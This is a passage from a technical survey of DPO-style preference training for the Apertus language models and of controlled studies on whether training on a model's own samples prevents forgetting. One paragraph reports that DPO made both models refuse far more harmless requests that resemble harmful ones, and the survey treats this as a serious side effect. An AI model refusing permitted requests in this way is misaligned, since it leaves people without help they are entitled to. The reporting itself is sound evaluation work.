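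The team later fixed the error. In the larger comparison, online training left HumanEval almost unchanged (84.1 to 83.5) and raised DROP from 48.5 to 51.4. This suggests that the outdated samples caused the losses, although the starting checkpoints also differed.

When the team repeated the comparison on four final SFT checkpoints, online training did as well as mixed training without the extra data. The team therefore chose online DPO alone for the final 8-billion-parameter model.

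### Who wrote the responses, and when

Earlier studies found a much larger advantage for online training. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) studied T5 models, which are now old. It compared policies at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, so that a method wouldn't get credit merely for moving further from that model. Both methods used the IPO loss, which resembles DPO's but sets a fixed target for the gap between the two log-ratios. On all four datasets, the online policies generally scored higher at a given divergence and reached a higher peak score.

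This was not obvious in advance, because both methods learned from the same human comparisons. The offline method trained the policy on them directly, while the online method used them to train a preference model, which then judged new responses. Tang and colleagues tested whether the offline data had too little variety or its responses were too poor, but neither explained the gap. Larger policies did not close it either, but replacing the offline responses with ones close to what the starting policy would write did help.

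The experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues isolate the effect of fresh sampling better than the Apertus comparison does. Their chat runs also paired the best response with the worst, but the same reward model scored the responses in every run, and even the offline responses came from the model being trained. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 27.3% to 53.2% with offline training and to 83.1% with fully online training, as judged by GPT-4-1106, an older model than GPT-4o.

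In the larger Apertus comparison, the order was reversed. Offline DPO raised the AlpacaEval score from 20.4 to 49.9, while online DPO raised it only to 38.6. This is probably because the offline responses came from much stronger models, so they could contain styles and explanations that the policy would rarely produce. Fixed samples from the policy itself contain only better and worse versions of its own early answers.

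The mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that online DPO doesn't need fresh samples at every update. Refreshing them less often could matter for large models, since the online stage of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus used 144 computing nodes. In the same mathematics runs, GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with its group's average, did about as well as online DPO, scoring 58.1% on MATH500.

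### Why the larger model started with fixed pairs

The online settings that worked for the smaller model did not suit the larger one. The team first tried them on the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.0 after SFT. The average response shrank from 280 to 160 tokens, the programming score fell from 60.5 to 44.3, and the mathematics score fell from 27.2 to 20.7. The overall average still rose from 46.3 to 47.6 because gains in other scores outweighed these losses. A lower learning rate and a larger β prevented most of the damage and raised the average to about 49.

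Another problem with Apertus 1.5 was that reinforcement learning had already shortened the larger model's responses from 367 to 253 tokens. The table shows the results of applying each kind of DPO to the checkpoint trained with reinforcement learning. Degenerate outputs are those that collapse into repetition.

| | Before DPO | Offline | Online | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 59.4 | 56.4 | 61.7 | 61.7 |
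| Instruction following | 88.5 | 84.1 | 88.5 | 88.6 |
| Chat | 19.5 | 39.5 | 24.2 | 24.4 |
| Mathematics | 35.7 | 34.2 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| Programming | 74.1 | 75.7 | 74.5 | 75.7 |
| Overall average | 54.0 | 56.1 | 55.5 | 55.6 |
| Response length (tokens) | 253 | 501 | 231 | 242 |
| Degenerate outputs (%) | 10.6 | 10.6 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

Online DPO could not restore the longer answers. If the policy samples only short answers, the judge can only choose the best of those, and training makes short answers even more likely. The offline pairs included fuller answers from other models, and training on them doubled the average answer length and the chat score.

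But offline DPO lowered the scores for knowledge, instruction following and mathematics, and did not reduce the repetition. Online DPO avoided those losses and made degenerate outputs much rarer. The team therefore ran offline DPO first and online DPO second, with half the learning rate used for the smaller model. The final model's responses averaged 495 tokens, and 3.3% of its outputs were degenerate.

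### Scores before and after preference training

In the production runs, preference training raised the smaller model's average score on 37 development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8%, and the larger model's from 55.3% to 61.2%. The smaller model used only online DPO, while the larger used offline and then online DPO. The starting scores are from the checkpoints after reinforcement learning. The table gives the average change in each category, in percentage points.

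| Category | 8B, online | 70B, offline then online |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +13.0 | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +2.6 | +2.7 |
| Mathematics | +4.1 | +4.8 |
| Programming | −1.6 | +1.3 |
| Cultural knowledge | +0.1 | +8.7 |
| Instruction following | +2.7 | −0.8 |
| Chat | +8.7 | +25.9 |
| Tool use | +13.1 | +12.5 |
| Safety | +3.9 | +5.4 |
| Agreement with the Swiss AI Charter | +22.5 | +21.3 |

Part of the rise in the overall average comes from gains in alignment, because ten of the 37 benchmarks measure chat, instruction following, truthfulness, bias, toxicity or agreement with the charter. The other 27, which measure capabilities, rose by an average of 4.9 points for the smaller model and 3.3 for the larger one.

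Eight individual scores fell for the smaller model and nine for the larger one. Both models scored lower on HellaSwag, HumanEval, XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another, in 15 languages) and INCLUDE-45 (regional knowledge). The smaller model's largest loss was 4.5 points on HellaSwag. The larger model lost 12.8 points on SQuADv2 and 8.5 on BIG-Bench Hard.

Scores on the six held-out benchmarks rose less, by 2.4 points for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger one, so some of the gains on the development benchmarks may reflect choices that suited those tests. But the models also improved on tasks that DPO did not include. On HELMET, a test of long documents, the smaller model's score rose from 41.1 to 48.5 at 8,000 tokens and from 19.7 to 23.1 at 128,000, although no training example in this stage was longer than about 4,000 tokens.

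The 37-benchmark average also doesn't measure a serious side effect, which is that the models refused far more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The smaller model's refusal rate on these requests rose from 7.6% to 79.0% during DPO, and the larger model's rose from 24.7% to 67.6%. Xu and colleagues warn that some of the requests are reasonable to refuse, so the absolute rates are too high as a measure of unnecessary refusals. The rise is still striking, particularly for the smaller model, whose judge scored only helpfulness.

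### New knowledge or better-formed answers?

The individual benchmark scores suggest that most of the 13-point gain on the knowledge benchmarks is not new knowledge. A real gain of that size would be remarkable, because this training mostly teaches a model which of its own answers is more helpful.

| Knowledge benchmark, 8B | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
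| CommonsenseQA | 50.8 | 27.6 | 75.5 |
| SQuADv2 | 10.1 | 13.5 | 30.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 48.1 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 40.1 | 43.0 | 49.4 |
| MMLU | 65.8 | 66.6 | 70.7 |
| HellaSwag | 72.7 | 71.4 | 66.9 |

CommonsenseQA alone accounts for about 8 of the 13 points. Its questions have five options, so a score of 27.6% is not far above the 20% expected from guessing. The model is very unlikely to have lost most of its common sense in reinforcement learning and regained it in DPO. An intermediate SFT checkpoint had already scored 74.5% before any preference training.

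The scoring method makes such swings possible. CommonsenseQA compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, without having it write an answer. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to submit its final answers through a special tool. This may have lowered the probability of any answer given without the tool, correct or not, and DPO may have reversed the effect. The larger model's 8.7-point gain in cultural knowledge looks similar. Most of it comes from CulturalBench, where the model's score fell from 75.6% to 55.3% during reinforcement learning and rose to 77.1% after DPO.

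SQuADv2 accounts for almost 3 more of the 13 points. It is scored by word overlap, which penalises unnecessary words. The larger model's score fell from 31.9 to 19.1 as its chat responses became twice as long, while its score on DROP, another reading test, rose by 2.8 points. Neither model's SQuADv2 score is a good measure of its reading comprehension.

A drop in degenerate outputs explains little of the smaller model's gain. Their share fell from 1.7% to 0.6%, which could add only about one point even if every repaired answer became correct. The model also did not gain by writing more, at least in chat, where its average response shortened from 359 to 338 tokens. The team did not measure response length on the knowledge tests.

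Without CommonsenseQA and SQuADv2, the average gain in the knowledge group is 3.3 points. Some of that gain may be real, because the model reasons in writing before it answers MMLU and MMLU-Pro questions, and better reasoning can raise the score without any new facts. Scores on three other tests that depend on regional knowledge, INCLUDE-44, INCLUDE-45 and SwitzerlandQA, changed by −0.1, −1.2 and +0.2 points, which suggests that the model did not learn many new facts.

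### A mathematics loss caused by the tokenizer

After DPO, the team tried a short final stage to bring the models closer to the Swiss AI Charter. The policy answers a prompt, and a judge model suggests how the answer could follow the charter better. A frozen copy of the policy then recalculates the probability of each token in the answer, given both the prompt and this feedback. Training moves the policy's own probabilities, given the prompt alone, towards the recalculated ones. The stage lasted 117 updates, at a fiftieth of the learning rate used for the smaller model's online DPO.

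In the first experiments on the 70-billion-parameter model, this stage lowered several scores, most noticeably in mathematics. The drop looked like an ordinary alignment tax, and the team released the larger model without this stage.

After the release, the team found that the DPO and charter runs had used inconsistent settings for the tokenizer, the program that divides text into the tokens a model reads. With consistent settings, the charter score rose by 2.4% and most other abilities did not change, though programming improved by 1.1% and chat declined by 1.2%. The loss in mathematics had come from the inconsistent settings, not from the charter training.

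The released 8-billion-parameter model did go through the charter stage, and its mathematics scores also fell, from 44.6 to 41.4 on MATH and from 80.7 to 78.6 on GSM8K. Xu and colleagues attribute only the larger model's drop to the tokenizer, so the training itself may have caused the smaller model's drop.

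## Whether sampling from the model itself prevents forgetting: three controlled studies

The Apertus comparison changed several settings besides the source of the responses, so it can't show whether training on a model's own samples protects its other abilities. Three studies tested this more directly. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) and *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) conclude that off-policy data cause much of the loss, and that models trained on their own fresh samples forget little. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) varied the source of the samples separately from other settings and found that the learning rate mattered far more than the source.

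The first two studies used verifiable rewards, and the third used a stronger model as a teacher. None used a learned reward model, so applying their results to preference training is an inference.

### The same questions, answered by different models

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use (choosing the right call to a piece of software). They trained some models with SFT and others with GRPO. For SFT, they sampled up to 16 answers to each mathematics question from DeepSeek R1 and kept one correct answer, and they did the same for chemistry with GPT-4o. The GRPO models learned from their own samples, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and no KL penalty. The researchers measured what the models lost on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming.

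Like Lin and colleagues, the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. As accuracy on the new task rose, the six benchmark scores hardly changed with GRPO but fell with SFT. The fall was steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss. On the chemistry questions, SFT had the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

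### Many correct answers, some closer to the original model

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues designed an experiment small enough to run about 500 times per method. They first trained a small network to label images of clothing and handwritten digits. They then trained it further on the digits alone and used its accuracy on clothing to measure how much it had forgotten. The digit task only required telling even from odd, so any even label was correct for any even digit.

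Many different output distributions are correct on this task. Suppose the original network spreads its probability equally over the five even labels when it sees an even digit. A network that always answers 0 for even digits is just as accurate as one that keeps the original spread, but its KL divergence from the original is log 5, or about 1.6, instead of zero. In one version of SFT, the training labels were 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, so the network had to move far from the original for no gain in accuracy.

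Across all the runs, a quadratic function of the divergence from the original network on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The same function fitted both SFT and reinforcement learning.

The researchers then tested whether SFT could avoid forgetting if its labels were close to the original network's behaviour. For each image, they calculated the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the original network's output, and drew the SFT labels from it. Training on these "oracle" labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off. Both tests used recorded data, so offline training does not have to cause forgetting if the data are close enough to what the model would have produced itself.

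*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) supports this with a mathematical model of classification. Even when every training example is correct, SFT can disturb earlier predictions by also fitting the examples' style.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward keeps the policy close

Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward tends towards nearby solutions without being told to. Suppose that an answer checker accepts a set S of responses, to which the original model π₀ gives a total probability of p. For any policy q that always answers correctly,

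KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ π₀ restricted to S) − log p

The restricted model keeps only the correct responses and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one. Since log p is fixed, the correct policy nearest to the original is the restricted model. Sampling from the original model and discarding incorrect responses produces exactly this distribution.

Reinforcement learning repeats a similar step from the current policy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this process converges to the nearest policy that is always correct. Neural networks don't generally meet these conditions, so the proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee that a real model will follow it.

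The argument is weaker for a learned reward model, because its scores are graded. In the earlier example with three responses, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a checker accepts B and C, the nearest correct policy gives them 0.75 and 0.25, and its divergence is 0.92. If a reward model instead scores the three responses 0, 1 and 2, the policy with the highest expected score always writes C, and its divergence is 2.30. No other policy scores as high, so fresh samples can't lead to an equally good one that is closer. Only a KL penalty or stopping early would keep the policy nearer to its starting point.

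### Fresh samples or negative examples?

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the policy's own samples and lowers the probability of wrong answers. Either difference could explain the result. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by comparing four methods on the chemistry task.

| Method | Source of the responses | Learns from wrong answers | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current policy | Yes | Little forgetting |
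| 1–0 Reinforce | Current policy | No | Similar to GRPO |
| SFT | Other models | No | More forgetting |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | Similar to SFT |

1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on correct answers sampled from the current policy throughout training. Its results resemble GRPO's, and SimPO's resemble SFT's, which suggests that forgetting depends on the source of the responses rather than the use of negative examples.

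SimPO is the method in this comparison closest to DPO, since it learns from fixed pairs of better and worse responses, but it has no reference model. DPO's loss depends on how far the model's preference between the two responses has shifted from the reference model's, so every pair starts at zero. SimPO's loss depends on the model's preference itself. If the model strongly favours the worse response, SimPO must reverse that preference before its loss becomes small, whereas DPO's loss can become small without a reversal. SimPO may therefore move the model further on such pairs. The experiment also covers only one task and one small model. Its result is a reason to suspect offline DPO of causing forgetting, but the Apertus team's offline DPO runs, which also used other models' responses, improved most benchmark scores.

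### Larger losses in a second study

Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured the gain as the rise in accuracy on the training task, and the loss as the average fall on the MATH benchmark, two safety tests and the other two tasks. These measures have the same form as the alignment gain and capability loss defined earlier.

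For SFT, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 wrote the answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. The table compares SFT on these answers with GRPO and with REINFORCE, an older and simpler reinforcement learning method. Each cell shows the gain, then the loss, in percentage points.

| Model and task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
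| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

On Countdown, GRPO gained far more than SFT and lost nothing, so a larger gain doesn't explain SFT's losses there. The Llama model lost more than Qwen on all three tasks, even though its training answers came from another Llama model.

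After SFT on Countdown, a number puzzle, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to 0.0%, and Qwen's fell from 36.5% to 0.4%. The models had probably stopped writing ordinary replies and begun to treat every prompt as a number puzzle, since losses this large are unlikely to come mostly from lost knowledge. After reinforcement learning on the same puzzles, the win rates were 42.0% for Llama and 34.6% for Qwen.

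Chen and colleagues also tested whether GRPO's KL penalty explained its advantage. Removing the penalty left the trade-off about the same, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Comparing each reward with the group's average, as GRPO does, wasn't essential either, because REINFORCE doesn't do this and also caused little forgetting. REINFORCE did lose 7.7 points on one task, so training on fresh samples doesn't always prevent a noticeable loss.

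### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

In the language models, Shenfeld and colleagues found a weaker relationship than in the digit experiment, with an R² of 0.71. Their measure is

average over new-task prompts of KL(π₀ ‖ π)

The divergence KL(π₀‖π) averages log(π₀/π) over the original model's responses, whereas the usual training penalty averages log(π/π₀) over the policy's responses. A developer training offline can therefore sample responses from the original model once, before training begins, and use them to track the divergence without sampling from the policy.

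In the digit experiment, the usual direction predicted forgetting almost as well (R² = 0.93). Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted it much less well (R² = 0.34 to 0.58).

Chen and colleagues tested the same predictor in their own models and found a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and capability loss, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. Some of their results for the two smallest models show the difficulty of predicting capability loss from divergence. "Self-SFT" means SFT on correct answers that the model wrote before training began.

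| Model and training | KL divergence | Capability loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, GRPO on Countdown | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Llama 1B, SFT on IFEval | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Self-SFT on MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Self-SFT on Countdown | 896.1 | 19.5 |

For these two models, GRPO always had a much smaller divergence and a much smaller loss than SFT on the same task. Across tasks, divergence is a poor guide to loss. The first row has a larger divergence than the second but no loss, and the divergences in the last two rows differ 300-fold while the losses differ by only 5.5 points. One reason may be that divergence is summed over the tokens of a response, so its scale depends on the length and form of the answers. Even on a single task, the method with the larger divergence did not always forget more. On MMLU, Llama 1B lost 28.9 points with SFT and 34.6 with Self-SFT, although SFT had the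 larger divergence.

These results don't establish a universal safe limit on KL divergence, but comparing the divergence between runs on the same data can still be useful. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) limited the drift directly by tying the model during SFT to an anchor that moves as training progresses. The model's general performance stayed close to the original, and it improved strongly on the target task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the circuits inside Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to find a better explanation of forgetting. SFT disrupted more of the circuits that the model had used before training than reinforcement learning did, but reinforcement learning was slower to learn the new task.

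### Forward and reverse KL

Chen and colleagues explain the advantage of fresh samples by the direction of the KL divergence. For a target distribution p and a policy π, the two directions are

forward: KL(p ‖ π), an average of log(p/π) over the target's responses

reverse: KL(π ‖ p), an average of log(π/p) over the policy's responses

SFT minimises the forward KL divergence from the source of its training text. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL divergence from the optimal policy, as the derivation of the common objective showed.

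The two directions penalise different mistakes. Suppose the target gives responses A and B a probability of 0.495 each and a bad response C a probability of 0.01. One policy nearly always writes A, and another writes both A and B but writes C too often.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

Researchers call forward KL mode-covering because it is lower for the policy that covers both good responses, and reverse KL mode-seeking because it is lower for the policy that concentrates on one. One would therefore expect reinforcement learning to cause more forgetting, because the policy could lose old behaviour while concentrating on the new.

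To explain why the opposite happened, Chen and colleagues simulated the policy as a curve with one or two peaks. An old peak represented prior knowledge and a new one represented the target task. If the policy had one peak, it had to leave the old position to reach the new one. By the time it reached a gain of 0.9, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. If the policy began with two peaks, reverse KL moved the spare peak to the target and left the old one largely unchanged. Forward KL also moved probability out of the old peak, which reduced the overlap by 0.12.

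A real language model has many kinds of behaviour, so the second case is more realistic. However, the two directions were also run at different learning rates. Forward KL reached the target at a rate of 0.15, while reverse KL used 0.01. Forward KL failed to learn the new peak at 0.01, and the researchers tested no rates in between, so it is unclear how much of the forgetting came from the direction of the KL and how much from the 15-fold higher rate. Reverse KL also began to forget when the researchers placed the new peak further away.

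### Refreshing the samples once per epoch

Sampling at every update takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues tested how often the samples need refreshing. Self-SFT, which uses only samples from the starting model, caused a lot of forgetting. Iterative SFT samples new answers at the start of each epoch, keeps the correct ones and trains on them. On both IFEval and MMLU, the two Qwen models trained this way were at least as accurate as with SFT on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO.

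Iterative SFT closely resembles the rejection-sampling fine-tuning that Lin and colleagues applied to OpenLLaMA-3B, but their model forgot despite new samples in every round. The most relevant difference is the reward. Lin and colleagues used a learned reward model to choose the best of 32 responses, which shifts the policy further in every round, however good it has become. The answer checker in iterative SFT keeps every correct response, so selection has less effect as the model's accuracy rises. The studies also differ in model, data and benchmarks, so this explanation is only a possibility.

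### Changing one thing at a time

SFT and reinforcement learning differ in the source of the text, the loss and the amount of feedback per token, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the text's source. Piskorz and colleagues avoided this problem with distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for the next token. The teacher was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, first fine-tuned on the task, and the student was a Llama model with 1 billion. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown.

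At each position in a response, training compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The response can come from either model, and the comparison can use KL divergence in either direction. The researchers tested all four combinations at two learning rates, with 150 updates and three seeds each. They measured forgetting on seven benchmarks outside the training task. The table gives the range over the four combinations.

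| | Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Change on other benchmarks (points) | At most 1.3 either way | −11.2 to −14.0 |
| Parameters left almost unchanged (%) | 85.3 to 89.6 | 51.9 to 60.0 |

The student forgot almost nothing at the lower learning rate and a great deal at the higher one, regardless of which model wrote the responses. In a finer sweep of learning rates on Countdown, training on the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting than training on the student's own text in nearly every comparison.

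With forward KL, the low rate preserved the gain on the new tasks, where accuracy was between 71% and 73% for both sources and both rates. With reverse KL, accuracy ranged from 35% to 72%. The direction of KL therefore affected how well the student learned but had little effect on forgetting, which counts against the mode-seeking explanation. This is an imperfect test of that explanation, because Piskorz and colleagues apply reverse KL one token at a time and ignore how changing one token alters the text that follows. Their update is therefore not the full gradient of the reverse divergence between whole responses.

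The gradients explain why reverse KL learned less reliably. Let s be the student's probability for a token and t the teacher's. A small rise in the student's raw score for that token changes the two divergences at the rates

forward: s − t

reverse: s · (log(s/t) − KL)

where KL is the reverse divergence at that position. The forward rate always lies between −1 and 1. If the student gives a token a probability of one in a million and the teacher gives it 0.5, the forward rate is about −0.5, a strong push to learn it. The reverse rate is about −0.00001 if there is only one other token, so the student learns almost nothing about the option it is missing. If the student favours a token that the teacher considers nearly impossible, the reverse rate can instead become very large and destabilise training. Reverse KL therefore did better on the student's own text at the lower learning rate, while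 forward KL worked with either source.

Fresh samples did have one clear benefit. Students trained on their own text for three-number Countdown puzzles scored 10 to 15% higher on harder, four-number puzzles, but the advantage did not reliably last after a further stage of reinforcement learning.

Piskorz and colleagues repeated the experiment without gradient clipping, with a sampled token in place of the full set of probabilities, and with Qwen models. They also ran a test on mathematics, where the teacher's answers averaged 622 tokens. There, the higher learning rate lowered the average score on the other benchmarks from about 41% to between 34% and 36%, while the lower rate left it roughly unchanged. The learning rate was the main influence on forgetting in all of these experiments. But no student had more than 1.5 billion parameters, and every teacher came from the student's own model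 family.

### Does detailed feedback explain the disagreement?

Chen and colleagues also tried a lower learning rate in their Self-SFT runs. Cutting it from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ reduced forgetting, but the model then missed the target accuracy, even after ten epochs instead of two. A low rate may work only with detailed feedback, which would reconcile this result with the distillation results. At each position, a teacher supplies a probability for every possible token, so small updates might be enough, whereas a recorded answer supplies only one token.

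Two results count against this. In the test with sampled tokens, the student received only one token from the teacher at each position under forward KL, and it still learned well. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) retested the worst case in the table above, SFT on MMLU with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, ordinary SFT matched GRPO's gain and lost essentially nothing on the other tests, even though it had no teacher to supply detailed feedback.

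Batch size matters because it sets the number of updates, and a model trained at a low learning rate can change more over many updates than over a few. Chen and colleagues trained on 12,000 MMLU examples in batches of 128, which gives about 188 updates in two epochs. Batches of 16 would give 1,500.

The rerun doesn't directly overturn the results of the failed low-rate runs, because those used the model's own recorded answers. Joshi and colleagues also had to infer some of the original settings. But the rerun shows that the largest loss attributed to off-policy data was avoidable even when training on off-policy data.

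They then used Qwen2.5-7B to compare SFT with on-policy self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that has seen a correct answer acts as the teacher. For each method, they chose the settings with the highest sum of gain and retention on validation data, except in tool use, which had too few examples for a separate validation set.

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss |
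|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SFT was competitive on the first two tasks but clearly worse on the bar exam. When the researchers allowed a loss of at most three points there, self-distillation gained 18.5 points and SFT gained 7.3. So careful settings removed the disadvantage of recorded data on some tasks but not all.

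The choice of settings can easily make a comparison misleading. In one tool-use experiment, two SFT runs differed by 1.03 points on the new task (one question out of 97) but by 9.27 points on other abilities. Choosing by the new-task score alone would have selected the run that forgot more. In chemistry, choosing SFT settings this way raised the gain on the new task by 2.2 points and the loss on other abilities by 7.1.

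This objection applies less strongly to Shenfeld and colleagues, because they compared the best trade-offs over many settings. Their SFT runs included batches as small as 16 but no learning rate below 1 × 10⁻⁵. The gap they found in the 3-billion-parameter model may be partly real, or it may shrink at lower learning rates.

A low learning rate isn't always safe either. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), one epoch of training on reasoning examples lowered the IFEval score of Qwen3-14B-Base from 64.2% to 54.3% at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and to 40.5% at 1 × 10⁻⁵. The model also learned less mathematics at the lower rate. Perhaps that run ended partway through a change in how the model writes, when the old habits had weakened and the new ones were not yet reliable. Forgetting thus depends on the combination of learning rate, number of updates and task.

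### Self-distillation in favour of fresh samples

The best recent evidence for on-policy data comes from two self-distillation studies. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method learned new skills with little loss of existing abilities, while SFT lost much more. Training offline on the same teacher's outputs gave worse results on the new task than training with fresh samples. However, the researchers chose the settings by performance on the new task alone, a practice that Joshi and colleagues criticise.

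Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems. Their method, SDPO, gives feedback on the model's attempt, such as an error message or a correct solution, to a copy of the model (the self-teacher), and trains the model towards the copy's token probabilities. They compared SDPO with GRPO and with SFT on correct answers that the same kind of self-teacher generated at the start of training.

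| | Programming | Average of other tests | Creative writing | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9 | 43.5 | 13.7 | 83.9 |
| SFT on the self-teacher's answers | 42.7 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 83.7 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 | 10.8 | 82.2 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 | 11.1 | 83.2 |

SDPO learned the most and forgot the least on average. But its average drop was only one point smaller than SFT's, and SFT did better on IFEval. SDPO's advantage was clearer on the programming task, where it led by six points. SDPO also gives feedback on many possible tokens at each position, while SFT gives it on one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the training text came from.

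SFT on the recorded answers did little damage, and those answers came from the model's own distribution, shifted by a hint. This resembles the oracle test with digits. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tool-use experiment, the teacher was also close to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for the model trained with SFT. Part of self-distillation's advantage may come from having a teacher close to the original model. That would also help to explain why Piskorz and colleagues, whose teacher was a separate model, saw heavy forgetting at a high learning rate even on the student's own text.

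Fresh samples also seem to have a practical benefit. Joshi and colleagues found that self-distillation avoided severe losses over a wider range of learning rates than SFT did. A developer who can test only a few settings may value that more than a small improvement in the best result.

### A test with a learned reward model

An experiment to settle this question for preference training would use the same chat model, prompts, frozen reward model and loss throughout, and vary only the source of the responses. It would compare fresh samples from the policy, samples recorded from the starting model, and responses from other models. The loss could be DPO or one that fits score differences, since both accept responses from any source. Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs already provide the first two sources.

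The essential addition is a full sweep of learning rates and batch sizes for every source, with several seeds. The researchers would then compare capability loss at equal chat quality, as judged by people or by a model that had no part in the training, because reward over-optimisation makes equal reward an inadequate basis for comparison. The outside tests should include written mathematics, programming and instruction following, because Joshi and colleagues found most of the damage in tasks where the model has to write its answer, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable.

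If fresh samples protect a model, they should cause less forgetting at the same chat quality, even when every source has its best settings. If the learning rate is the main cause, the three sources should give similar results once each is well tuned. A third possibility is that chat-only training damages mathematical ability whatever the source, as the loss in Lanchantin and colleagues' fully online chat run suggests. Repeating the experiment with mathematics prompts mixed in would test this.

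## Counting answers lost and gained: a study of post-trained models

A benchmark's average score can hide losses. If a model forgets one US president and learns about another, its score stays the same, but it can no longer answer questions about the first. Harmon and colleagues therefore compared almost thirty pairs of models question by question on twelve public benchmarks. Each pair consisted of a public model and a version of it that had been trained further.

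### Forgetting and backward transfer

For a test of N questions, Harmon and colleagues count two kinds of change:

forgetting: F = (questions right before and wrong after) / N

backward transfer: BT = (questions wrong before and right after) / N

The fall in average accuracy is F − BT, so F and BT can cancel out. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 800 right before training and 700 right afterwards.

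| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 650 | 150 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The average falls by 10 points, but raw forgetting is 15%. The same effect appears in public models. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, after a correction for guessing, 10.8% of answers had gone from right to wrong and 11.4% from wrong to right, so the average hardly moved.

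### Correcting for lucky guesses

Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. The correction assumes that a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question picks an option uniformly at random, and that its guesses before and after training are independent.

With k options, a guess is wrong k − 1 times for every time it is right. A model with accuracy a therefore owes a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of its answers to luck. Multiplying this by the error rate after training gives the forgetting expected from chance:

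F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) · (1 − a_after)

In the example, this is 0.2/3 · 0.3 = 0.02. Subtracting it from the raw 15% leaves a corrected forgetting of 13%. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the formula sets the result to zero. The chance term for backward transfer is the same, so corrected backward transfer is 3%, and the difference between the two is still 10 points.

Harmon and colleagues illustrate the correction with the same fall from 80% to 70%, and say that it lowers the estimate of forgetting from 10% to about 6%, but their formula gives 8%. The raw figure of 10% is also correct only if the model gained no answers.

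They report a ceiling as well, which is the share of answers that the model knew before training:

F_max = (k · a_before − 1)/(k − 1)

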